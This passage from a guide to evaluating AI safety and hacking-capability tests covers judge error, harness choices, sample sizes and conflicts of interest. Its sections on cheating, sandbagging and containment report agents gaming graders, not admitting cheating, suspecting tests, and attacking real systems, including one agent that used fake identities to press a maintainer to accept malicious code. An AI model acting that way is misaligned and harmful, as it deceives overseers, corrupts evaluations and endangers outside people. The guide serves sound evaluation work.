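Here α is the true rate, the share of attacks that really succeed. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of these that the judge counts as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that the judge wrongly counts as successes.

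In their example, two models are equally safe, with half of each model's responses really harmful (α = 0.5), and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The published rates are nevertheless 46% for model A and 60% for model B. Out of 100 responses from A, the judge catches 38 of the 50 harmful ones (a TPR of 0.76) and wrongly flags 8 of the 50 harmless ones (an FPR of 0.16), for a total of 46. For B, it catches 45 (a TPR of 0.90) and wrongly flags 15 (an FPR of 0.30), for a total of 60.

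The 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge. Such a gap can appear even when the same judge scores both models and is equally accurate overall on each. A larger test set wouldn't remove it.

False positives matter most when a model is very safe. If a model fulfils 2% of harmful requests, and the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, the published rate will be about 7%, and nearly three-quarters of the counted successes will be false. Repeated tries make this worse. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses at random, a best-of-392 test will show a 98% attack success rate for a model that never gives a harmful response. In practice a judge's mistakes are seldom random, so the inflation could be smaller, but testers should check any best-of-K success by hand before counting it.

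Judges can make different mistakes with different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which two judges often mistook a harmless type of response from Claude 2.1 for compliance, but rarely made this mistake with other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge put the attack success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge built on ChatGPT put it at 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet, so which model looked safer depended on the judge.

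The type of attack can also affect the judge's scoring. Some jailbreaks make a model produce nonsense, which certain judges count as a success. Huang and colleagues had to filter out some responses that their judge had flagged but that contained no readable text.

### Checking the judge against people

The remedy is to have people label a sample of each model's responses. They first need a written rule for what counts as a success, because without one the judge's scores can't be right or wrong. For the fraud test, the rule might be that the message must be complete enough to send.

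Suppose the judge has given model B its 60%. The tester draws 40 responses at random from those the judge counted as successes and 40 from those it counted as failures. Two people then label all 80 without seeing the judge's verdict or the model's name, and settle their disagreements afterwards. If they confirm 30 of the 40 successes and find that 5 of the 40 failures were really successes, the corrected rate is

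0.60 × 30/40 + 0.40 × 5/40 = 0.50.

The tester then does the same for model A, where the correction would go the other way, from 46% up to 50%. Sampling the failures is essential because a tester who checks only the counted successes will find the false alarms but none of the harmful responses that the judge missed.

With 80 labels, the corrected figure is still uncertain by about 9 percentage points either way, not counting the uncertainty from the choice of requests. That many labels is enough to show that a judge is as inaccurate as this one, but not to separate two models that differ by 3 points. The tester should publish the judge's error rates for each model and how often the two people disagreed, since their disagreements show how vague the rule is.

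### Harness, budget and access

Testing agents involves choices that a simple question-and-answer test doesn't. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends different set-ups for testing claims about capability, comparisons between models, and claims about safeguards. Part of the playbook concerns how outsiders should test OpenAI's own models.

A capability claim concerns what a model can do under the best conditions, so OpenAI recommends testing with the strongest credible harness and the tools and budget that a capable user would have. GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the harness condensed earlier work and kept the important parts available. Budget can matter just as much. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) raised the budget on its simulated networks from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models process),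 performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget. A score from such a test is a lower bound on the model's capability, and OpenAI rightly says that testers should describe it as one.

OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success. If an attack works once in a hundred tries and each try costs $2, a success costs $200 on average, so the 1% success rate won't deter a thief who expects to steal $50,000.

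OpenAI also wants models tested under the same conditions when they are being compared, but it accepts either a single shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses chosen in advance. Its example is METR, a research non-profit that estimates how long a task AI agents can complete. When METR changed its tasks and software, it announced the change and retested models under the new conditions. A shared harness may still hide what some models can do, so it is better suited to ranking models than to describing the limits of any one model.

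If a developer claims that its filters withstand experts, experts should test them and be free to build their own tools. AISI's specialists tested GPT-5.5 this way. They found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that works across many requests, and built a harness that applied it to the harmful cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. Testing a few hand-typed prompts would have supported only a much narrower claim.

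OpenAI asks evaluators to run its models at least once in Codex, its own agent software, and suggests Codex as a possible shared harness for comparing companies' coding agents. This could serve OpenAI's interests by favouring the models Codex was built for. The choice of harness can change scores considerably. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a puzzle benchmark unrelated to security, with a harness specialised for its developer and 62.7% with the neutral one. But Peng and colleagues found that an open-source harness usually beat the developer's on EVMbench.

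The playbook also warns that a safeguard test can exaggerate a danger if the attacker's budget is too large. This is true, but it also suits the company whose safeguards are being tested, so the evaluator should set the budget. Most of the other advice is for testers to try harder, which could make OpenAI's models look more dangerous, though a company that sells capable models may not mind a high capability score.

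A good report of a capability test includes the number of attempts, the cost and the kind of access. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* includes all three. AISI had spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, with a median time of about 15 hours and a median cost of $168. The version AISI tested lacked the public version's guardrails against cyberattacks, so the result is strong evidence of the model's capability but little evidence of what an ordinary customer could get it to do. The earlier GPT-6 Astra solved every run it finished, but readers would also need to know how many it didn't finish.

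### When the model cheats

An agent with tools can sometimes get a high score without doing the task. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) divides this cheating into two types. In solution contamination, the agent finds the answer, for example by searching the web for a walkthrough of a hacking exercise. In grader gaming, it takes advantage of a weakness in the scoring. For example, some agents that were supposed to exploit a particular flaw in a server crashed the server instead, and the automatic scorer gave them credit.

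CAISI searched its old records for successes due to cheating. These successes made up at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises, and at least 4.8% of runs on CVE-Bench, an internal benchmark. If a model had a success rate of 10% and 4.8% of its runs were successes due to cheating, cheating would account for nearly half of its score.

The scoring rule for cheating can matter more than anything else in the test. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half of the time. METR calculated it under three rules:

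| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | none given |

All three estimates describe the same model on the same tasks, and METR considers none of them robust. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model couldn't have solved the task without cheating, so it may underestimate the model's ability. Discarding the runs with cheating biases the sample if the model cheats most when it is stuck, and it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative. Counting cheating as success treats exploiting a flaw in the test as equivalent to solving the task.

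METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Relying on scores from OpenAI makes this conclusion less independent than the rest of the evaluation.

Something similar happened in METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5.4, according to OpenAI's playbook. Human reviewers found cheating among the successes, and the estimate fell from about 13 hours to about 6. The full title of METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

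AISI looked for cheating in its own hacking exercises and published the results in July 2026. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as an action outside the task's scope or against its rules, taken to reach the goal by a shortcut. Every model AISI examined tried to cheat at least some of the time without being prompted. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the number of models as five and the rate for GPT-5.4 as 14.1%. More capable models were not consistently more likely to cheat, so AISI suspects that the details of training matter a lot.

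AISI's 14.1% and CAISI's 0.3% are compatible because AISI counted attempts to cheat, whether or not they worked, while CAISI counted only runs that succeeded because of cheating. AISI says its staff read the transcripts behind all its published capability results to make sure cheating hasn't inflated them, and that as far as it knows they haven't missed any.

To find the attempts, AISI used another model as a monitor, which does the same job as a judge. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how many cases it missed by running it on cheating that people had found by hand. This is good practice, but people can only find the kinds of cheating they know how to spot, so AISI treats its rates as lower bounds.

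Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor way to find out. The models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half of the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. In some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

In a security test, some cheating is evidence of danger, because criminals don't follow a test's rules. An agent that breaks into the wrong machine on a simulated network may have shown a skill that would work on a real one, while looking up the answer online shows only that the answer was available. The tester can set the scoring rule before the test, count all cheating as failure in the main result, and separately list the shortcuts that would also work outside the test. If the result changes a lot under another scoring rule, as METR's did, the report should include both figures.

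METR thinks the wording of the task can affect how often a model cheats, so clear rules in the prompt also help. AISI has released a free tool, Transect, that helps evaluators follow what an agent did and check their interpretation against the transcript.

A model could also fail on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. OpenAI describes a test by Apollo, another outside evaluator, that led GPT-5.5 to understand that high scores might get it retrained or kept from release. GPT-5.5 still answered almost everything correctly. But in 52% of those samples, its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected a test, compared with none of the control samples. The high scores are reassuring, but they can't show how the model would behave if it didn't suspect a test.

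### Keeping the test away from real systems

In 2026, several tests of hacking ability reached real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes one of the best-documented cases. In late July, AISI ran seven models on two simulated networks, 122 times in all. It found that agents took 19 actions against real targets on the internet, across 10 of those runs. In the most serious incident, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

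AISI had given the agents internet access to let them download tools as a real attacker would, so they had not escaped from a sealed environment. It had also switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full ability, and had not told the agents what they must not do online. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going beyond its scope, but agents also misbehaved in other runs where the task was solvable.

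Irregular, a private company that evaluates models for developers, ran tests in an environment that was supposed to have no internet connection. The prompts stated this, but a configuration error left the environment connected. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had attacked a real website during an Irregular test because the website had the same name as the exercise's fictional target.

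Poor containment also makes the measurement less reliable. In AISI's test, 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 involved unsanctioned actions, compared with 1 of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs influenced each other, so these counts don't show that Mythos 5 is about seven times as likely to misbehave. One agent had left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol reused a login token that another company's agent had left in public. Nobody can therefore treat the runs as separate trials or attribute each one entirely to the model that was running.

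Testers disagree about how much to restrict agents' internet access. Irregular told CyberScoop that controlled access is "at times critical for realistic evaluations". But after the incidents, it cut off all internet access for the models it tests until it has a new containment process, according to a person familiar with the matter quoted by Semafor. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* outlines the company's corrective measures and its plans for a white paper on running such tests safely. One critic told The Record that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader".

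For most tests, restricting internet access seems worth the loss of realism. The tester can put the necessary tools inside the environment before the test, or allow connections only to a short list of sites. This protects the public and also stops agents from looking up the answers, which would inflate their scores. An agent without the internet may do worse than a real attacker would, but the tester can say so and report the score as a lower bound.

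Some precautions take little effort. Before they start, testers can try to reach the internet from inside the environment. They can give fictional targets names ending in ".test", which is reserved so that no real site can use it. They can also confirm that the task has a solution, since models are more likely to cheat on an impossible one. A monitor that can stop a run in progress takes more work. AISI had only general security monitoring, which detected the unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began.

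AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that by 1 October AISI had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and was ready to resume most of its evaluations. A team that only sends questions to a chatbot needs far fewer of these precautions, because a chatbot without tools can't act outside the conversation.

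## How many tests are enough

After choosing the requests, the harness and the judge, testers must decide how many requests to send. One success proves that an attack is possible, but telling two similar models apart can take thousands of requests.

In an invented example, two chatbots each get 60 harmful requests, and each request is tried once. Model A gives the harmful help for 6 of them (10%) and model B for 15 (25%). Model A looks safer, but some or all of the gap could be luck.

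### The range around one rate

If the tester repeated the test with 60 new requests from the same population, A might fail on 4 or 9 instead of 6. The textbook 95% interval turns this variation into a range:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

Here p̂ is the measured rate and n is the number of requests. The square root is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one. For model A it is 3.9 percentage points, so the interval runs from 2.4% to 17.6%.

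The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the formula for AI tests and asks developers to report the standard error beside every score. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that many AI tests are too small for it. They simulated tens of thousands of tests with known true rates. With 100 questions, the 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

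That figure is an average over true rates from 0% to 100%. The formula does much worse near 0% and 100%, where many security results lie. A model that fails on 1% of harmful requests will refuse every request in 37% of tests with 100 requests. The measured failure rate and the standard error are then both 0, so the "95% interval" runs from 0% to 0%. If the model fails once, the interval includes negative failure rates, which are impossible.

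Wilson's interval avoids both problems. It contains every true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured one, with the standard error calculated from the true rate instead of the measured one. Solving for the two ends gives

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, is calculated directly from the binomial distribution, without a bell-curve approximation. For model A, its lower end is the true failure rate at which 6 or more failures in 60 tests would have a probability of 2.5%. Its upper end is the rate at which 6 or fewer would have that probability.

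| Failures | Textbook interval | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 60 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 6.0% | 0% to 6.0% |
| 6 of 60 (model A) | 2.4% to 17.6% | 4.7% to 20.1% | 3.8% to 20.5% |
| 15 of 60 (model B) | 14.0% to 36.0% | 15.8% to 37.2% | 14.7% to 37.9% |

The exact interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, but it is usually wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues therefore prefer Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one, which starts by assuming that every rate is equally likely and updates that assumption with the results. With thousands of independent requests and a rate well away from 0% and 100%, all these methods give nearly the same answer. Free software can calculate Wilson's interval in one line of code, so there is little reason to use the textbook formula for a success rate.

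### When every attack fails

Zero successes is a common result in security tests, and the calculation is short enough to do by hand. If the true success rate is p, the probability that n independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Attacks, all unsuccessful | Upper bound on the true success rate |
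|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Dividing 3 by n gives almost the same numbers. The bound is one-sided because the tester only wants to know how high the rate could be. This makes it a little lower than the upper end of a two-sided interval. The 13% limit given earlier for the 22 blockchain thefts comes from this formula.

A developer who wants to claim a success rate below 1% therefore needs at least 299 attacks with no successes, or about 473 if the plan allows for one. The developer should choose between these designs before the test, because adding attacks after a success is another way of stopping when the result looks good.

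The same formula works when every attack succeeds. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 attempts on AISI's simulated network imply a true success rate of at least 78% on that network. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed all six of the longest tasks in AISI's set of short hacking exercises on every attempt. If those six were a random sample of long tasks, Mythos Preview could still be unable to do up to 39% of such tasks. AISI acknowledges that a larger set might include long tasks that are harder or easier for models.

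### The gap between two models

The Wilson intervals for A and B overlap between 15.8% and 20.1%. This overlap does not mean that there is no real difference, though readers often take it that way. For the true rates to be equal, A's measured rate would have to be too low and B's too high, both by a fair amount, which is less likely than either error alone. The tester should calculate an interval for the difference itself.

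Suppose models A and B were each tested on a separate random sample of 60 requests. The difference between them is 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 28 points by Newcombe's method, which combines the two Wilson intervals. B is probably less safe than A, but the gap could be very small or large.

Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.053, which is the probability that the 21 failures, if allocated at random between the models, would split at least as unevenly as 6 and 15. The difference is therefore not significant by the usual 5% rule, although the interval just excludes zero.

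The two methods disagree because, as Bowyer and colleagues point out, Fisher's test is conservative, especially in small samples. Their Bayesian method gives a probability of about 98% that B's true failure rate is higher than A's. None of these figures is wrong, but a tester who reports only the most convenient one is being selective. It is better to name the method in the plan and describe a result this close to the significance threshold as borderline.

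### Using the same requests for both models

Testers usually send both models the same requests. This allows a paired comparison, which reduces the effect of chance in the choice of requests. Suppose the 60 results are as follows.

| | B refuses | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | 42 | 12 |
| A fails | 3 | 3 |

On 45 of the requests the models did the same thing, so those requests don't favour either model. On the other 15, only A failed 3 times and only B failed 12 times. If the models were equally safe, each of the 15 would be like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 3 and 12, in either direction, is

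2 × (1 + 15 + 105 + 455) / 2^15 ≈ 0.035.

This calculation is McNemar's exact test, and by it the difference is significant at the 5% level. Miller's paired method, which calculates the standard error from the differences on each request, gives an interval of about 3 to 27 points.

Pairing helps more when the two models tend to refuse the same requests. By Miller's formula, if two models' scores are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference (the square of its standard error). The correlation between A and B is only about 0.2, so pairing helps less.

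The p-value depends on which requests each model failed on, as well as how many. If B had failed on all 6 of the requests that A failed on, plus 9 more, the p-value would be 0.004. If the models had never failed on the same request, it would be 0.078. Readers cannot do the better test, which compares the models request by request, if a report gives only "10% against 25%". Testers should therefore publish the result for every request, replacing dangerous wording with code numbers if necessary.

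### Choosing the number in advance

The power of a test is the probability that it will detect a difference of a given size. Testers conventionally aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level. With separate samples for the two models, they need about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

requests per model, where p₁ and p₂ are the two true rates. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power.

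| True failure rates | Requests needed per model |
|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | 59 |
| 10% and 20% | 197 |
| 10% and 15% | 683 |
| 10% and 12% | 3,839 |

Sixty requests are enough to detect a 20-point gap between two products, but a test that size would detect a 10-point gap only about a third of the time. So if a vendor uses 60 requests and finds "no significant difference" between its product and a rival's, that result is hardly any evidence that the two are equally safe.

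Small tests also exaggerate the differences they detect. With 60 requests per model and true rates of 10% and 20%, the measured gap must be about 13 points or more to be statistically significant. Every significant result in the right direction will therefore overstate the true 10-point gap by at least a quarter.

Giving both models the same requests and comparing the paired results reduces the number of requests needed. If the results for the two models have a correlation of 0.5, about 103 shared requests can separate 10% from 20%, instead of 197 for each model. Small differences still require large samples. In Miller's worked example, a paired test needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point gap (about 727 after correcting an error in his variance), and he suggests that new benchmarks should contain at least 1,000. This is probably unrealistic when each test is a day-long simulated attack,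 but testers who send text requests to a chatbot have less reason to use a smaller sample.

Testers can't know the true rates beforehand, but they can estimate them from a small pilot or earlier results. They can also rearrange the formula to calculate the smallest gap that an existing benchmark could detect. If that gap is 15 percentage points and nobody expects one larger than 5, the comparison isn't worth running.

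Another approach is to continue testing until the estimate is precise enough. AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that keeps running tests where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimates are precise or stable. Stopping when an interval is narrow is much safer than stopping when a difference becomes significant, because a narrow interval can favour either model. The tester must still use a sound interval, because the textbook one has zero width if the first five responses are all refusals, which would end the test too early.

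### Related requests and repeated tries

All of these calculations assume independent tests. When tests come in groups, such as repeated tries at one request or rewordings of one scenario, the effective sample size is

total tests / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The number of tests in each group is m, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. Every test counts in full when ρ is 0, but each group counts as a single test when ρ is 1.

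Suppose a tester tries 50 requests 10 times each, and the correlation between results from the same request (ρ) is 0.5. The 500 results give about as much information as 91 independent tests (500/5.5). More tries per request could never raise this above 100. Trying 91 different requests once each would estimate the one-attempt rate equally well with less than a fifth as many tries.

Repeated tries are still needed to measure a best-of-K rate and to find out whether a model fails on the same requests every time. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton, describes more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, in which they ran each task five times. The same agent often succeeded on some runs of a task and failed on others under identical conditions. A developer can fix consistent failures more easily than unpredictable ones, and a single run can't distinguish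 between the two.

The Princeton researchers also found that trivial changes in wording could make an agent fail, so testing several wordings of a request adds some information. For the first section's 20 requests with five wordings each, a correlation of 0.5 between results for the same request would make the 100 results worth about 33 independent tests. If the model treated every wording of a request alike, they would be worth 20.

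Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked the effect of grouping on real results. The larger effect was on a set of school maths problems in which each template produces many versions of a problem. A small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when the 100 problems came from only 10. With 10 templates, the usual 95% intervals, which treat the problems as independent, contained the score for the whole set only 51% of the time. A security test that puts many requests through a few jailbreak templates could have the same weakness.

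The correlation varies too much to guess. It was 0.74 for the maths templates but typically under 0.04 for programming tasks from the same code repository. Even at that low correlation, 40 programming tasks from only two repositories gave about as much information as 26 randomly chosen ones. Qiu recommends estimating the correlation from earlier results or from a pilot with at least 15 sources, then multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). For 10 templates with 10 problems each, this made the interval 2.8 times as wide, and it then contained the right score about 93% of the time. For best-of-16 rates, the corrected interval contained the right value only 76% of the time, so best-of-K results from a few templates need extra caution.

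Testers can also estimate the correlation from the results, using clustered standard errors. When Miller applied them to Anthropic models' results on DROP, a benchmark with several questions about each passage of text, the standard error tripled from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so DROP's 9,622 questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. The method needs many groups, however. Bowyer and colleagues found that it also produced overly narrow intervals in small samples, and that only a Bayesian model of the groups performed well. If a security test has only three or four scenarios, writing more of them will help far more than using a better formula.

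Some testers set the temperature to zero to try to remove the variation between tries. Miller advises against this because it changes the model under test. Suppose a model has to answer each request with "yes" or "no" and, at its normal temperature, has a 30% chance of saying yes to each harmful one. At zero temperature it always gives the more likely answer, "no", so the measured failure rate is 0% every time the test is run, although the rate at the normal setting is still 30%.

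### These requests, or others like them

The right interval also depends on whether the claim covers only the requests in the test or similar requests too. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST as AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark. Generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider population of similar questions that could have been included.

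Suppose the overall failure rate is 20% in the invented test with 50 requests and 10 tries each. If the claim concerns only those 50 requests, the only source of chance error is the model's variation from try to try, and the margin of error is about 2.5 points either way. If the claim covers similar requests, the choice of requests adds more chance error, and the margin is 8.2 points. A tester who treats the 500 tries as independent gets 3.5 points, which is too wide for the first claim and too narrow for the second.

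Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly on the wider range of similar questions. According to NIST's summary of the report, this is true of some pairs of models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Benchmark accuracy is enough for a developer checking whether an update has fixed 50 known weaknesses, but a customer who wants to know how a chatbot will handle future fraud attempts needs generalized accuracy. Most public claims about safety are about generalized accuracy, even when their error bars are for benchmark accuracy.

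Keller and colleagues recommend estimating generalized accuracy with generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. In tests of 22 AI models on three benchmarks, this method gave narrower intervals than simple averages did, but it requires more assumptions. It also separates variation between questions from variation between tries at the same question. In NIST's example, AI models scored about 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. On the table task, the AI models' results were more consistent across tries at the same question but varied more between questions. More tries per question would therefore reduce uncertainty less on the table task, which mainly needs more questions.

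A paired test and a Wilson interval for each model are probably enough to compare two models on 60 requests. The more elaborate method makes most sense for an institute that has results from many models on the same questions.

### Comparing many models or categories

If a report compares two equally safe models in ten separate categories of harm, each at the 5% significance level, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. A headline about the one category with a statistically significant difference would then quite likely be false.

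The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, a p-value has to be below 0.005 to count as significant, so the 0.035 from the paired test of A and B no longer would. Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, and stops at the first that is too large.

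At the stricter threshold of 0.005, separating 10% from 20% takes 333 requests per model instead of 197. Evaluators can avoid the larger sample by naming one main comparison in the plan and presenting the others as suggestions for further testing.

Rankings have the same problem, though less obviously. Suppose a vendor tests twelve models, each with a true failure rate of 20%, and gives each its own random sample of 60 requests. On average, the best and worst scores will differ by about 17 points by chance alone. That difference is larger than the gap between A and B, and it would look convincing in a bar chart without confidence intervals.

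### Three runs in ten, then six

AISI's tests of Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026 illustrate what a small number of runs can support. One test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI reported that a newer version had finished it in 6 of 10.

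The first of the three successes was enough to prove that the model can do the task. If the purpose is to warn companies with weak defences, further runs add little. The success rates are much less certain, with Wilson intervals of 11% to 60% for the older version and 31% to 83% for the newer one.

The apparent doubling could easily be chance. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.37, and the interval for the difference runs from 12 percentage points worse to 60 percentage points better. Distinguishing a true rate of 30% from one of 60% would take about 40 runs of each version, and AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run.

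AISI describes the newer version's results as stronger and has some other evidence for this. The newer version finished a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, whereas the older one never did. AISI's posts don't give the number of attempts the older version made on that network. If it also made ten, an exact test combining both networks gives a p-value of about 0.07, which makes an improvement fairly likely but does not establish it.

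News reports made finer comparisons from the same network. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 runs, against 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. AISI's May post also reports 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. With ten runs, one extra success moves the rate by 10 percentage points, so neither figure shows which model is better. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* was more careful about AISI's separate set of expert exercises, calling GPT-5.5 possibly the strongest model so far but noting that its lead over Mythos Preview was within the margin of error.

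Counting the steps completed in each run uses more of the data than counting finished attacks. The older version of Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Ten runs of 32 steps aren't 320 independent tests, because an agent that gets stuck on one step may never reach the later ones. AISI could compare the models' step counts, treating each run as one observation.

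*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) classifies The Last Ones as a single long task. In NIST's terms, the ten runs measure performance on a benchmark with one question. They provide almost no basis for estimating how often the model would succeed on other company networks, and even 1,000 runs wouldn't change that. To estimate that rate, AISI would need to test the model on more networks.

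### What more tests cannot cure

A larger sample reduces only the error due to chance, not the errors from unrepresentative requests or a faulty judge. A large test can therefore mislead readers more than a small one. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 20%, but a flaw in the test raises the expected result to 25%. The 95% interval would include the true rate about 79% of the time with 100 requests but only about 5% of the time with 1,000, even though the larger test would look more authoritative. Testers with a large budget should therefore spend some of it on checking the judge and finding requests from new sources.

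More runs also can't add a condition that the test leaves out. AISI says its simulated networks have no active defenders or defensive tools, and the test does not penalize models for actions that would set off alarms. AISI therefore can't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. It plans to build networks with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. A well-defended company would learn more from even ten runs on one of those networks than from another thousand on The Last Ones.

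## Finding, disclosing and limiting conflicts of interest

Running more tests also doesn't correct for a tester who wants a particular answer. Such a tester seldom needs to make up data, because the choice of requests, number of tries, judge or model version can change an attack success rate by tens of percentage points. There is usually a defensible reason for the choice that gives the result the tester wants. Readers who know what a publisher stands to gain can tell which choices to check first.

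### Which way each publisher leans

A vendor that sells protection against jailbreaks, as Cisco does, benefits when unprotected models look weak. Readers can check its evaluations for choices that raise the measured attack success rate, such as counting any success across many tries, using a judge that accepts vague answers, including borderline requests, and testing old or lightly guarded models. When the vendor tests its own product, it benefits from a low rate, and a single try with well-known attacks gives the most flattering score. A vendor that tests the unprotected model in ways that raise the rate and the protected model in ways that lower it will exaggerate the product's benefit.

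A developer wants its released model to look safe, which biases the same choices in the opposite direction. For tests of hacking ability, its interests are mixed. A high score impresses customers and investors, but a score above a danger threshold in the developer's own safety policy may oblige it to add safeguards or delay a release. A weak harness or a small token budget lowers the score. Readers therefore need to know what the developer has promised to do at each score before they can guess whether it would prefer a high or a low one.

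A contracted evaluator needs the developer to invite it back. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. METR has long said that it accepts free model access but no payment for its evaluations, so money can't fully explain this pressure. The pressure probably affects scope and wording more than numbers. An evaluator might accept a short testing period, drop a question the developer dislikes, or describe a serious weakness as an area for improvement. Evaluators also have an incentive to raise alarm, because demand for their work depends on people believing that models could be dangerous.

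A company that evaluates a rival's model gains if that model looks worse than its own. It can run the rival's model in an unsuitable harness, compare its own newest model with the rival's previous one, or choose tasks that its own product handles well. Leaving its own product out of the test only partly solves the problem, because customers who read that every rival is unsafe may still conclude that the company's product is safer.

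A government institute may favour domestic developers, for instance by testing foreign models more severely. Its ministers may want alarming results to support a law they have proposed, or reassuring results to justify not legislating. If developers give it early access voluntarily, it also has a reason to stay on good terms with them, as a contracted evaluator does.

These interests make some results more believable than others, though they don't show that any result is wrong. A vendor deserves more trust when it reports that a free model resisted all its attacks than when it reports that every model failed.

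### Evidence that sponsors affect results

The best measurements of how funding relates to results come from medicine. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to report results that favoured the product (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to draw favourable conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies had favourable results, about 64% of the company-funded ones would.

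Standard checks of study quality did not explain the gap. The company-funded studies did about as well as other studies on randomisation and follow-up, and better on blinding, but their conclusions agreed less often with their own results. Much of the bias may therefore come from choices that these checks don't cover, such as comparing a new drug with too low a dose of the old one.

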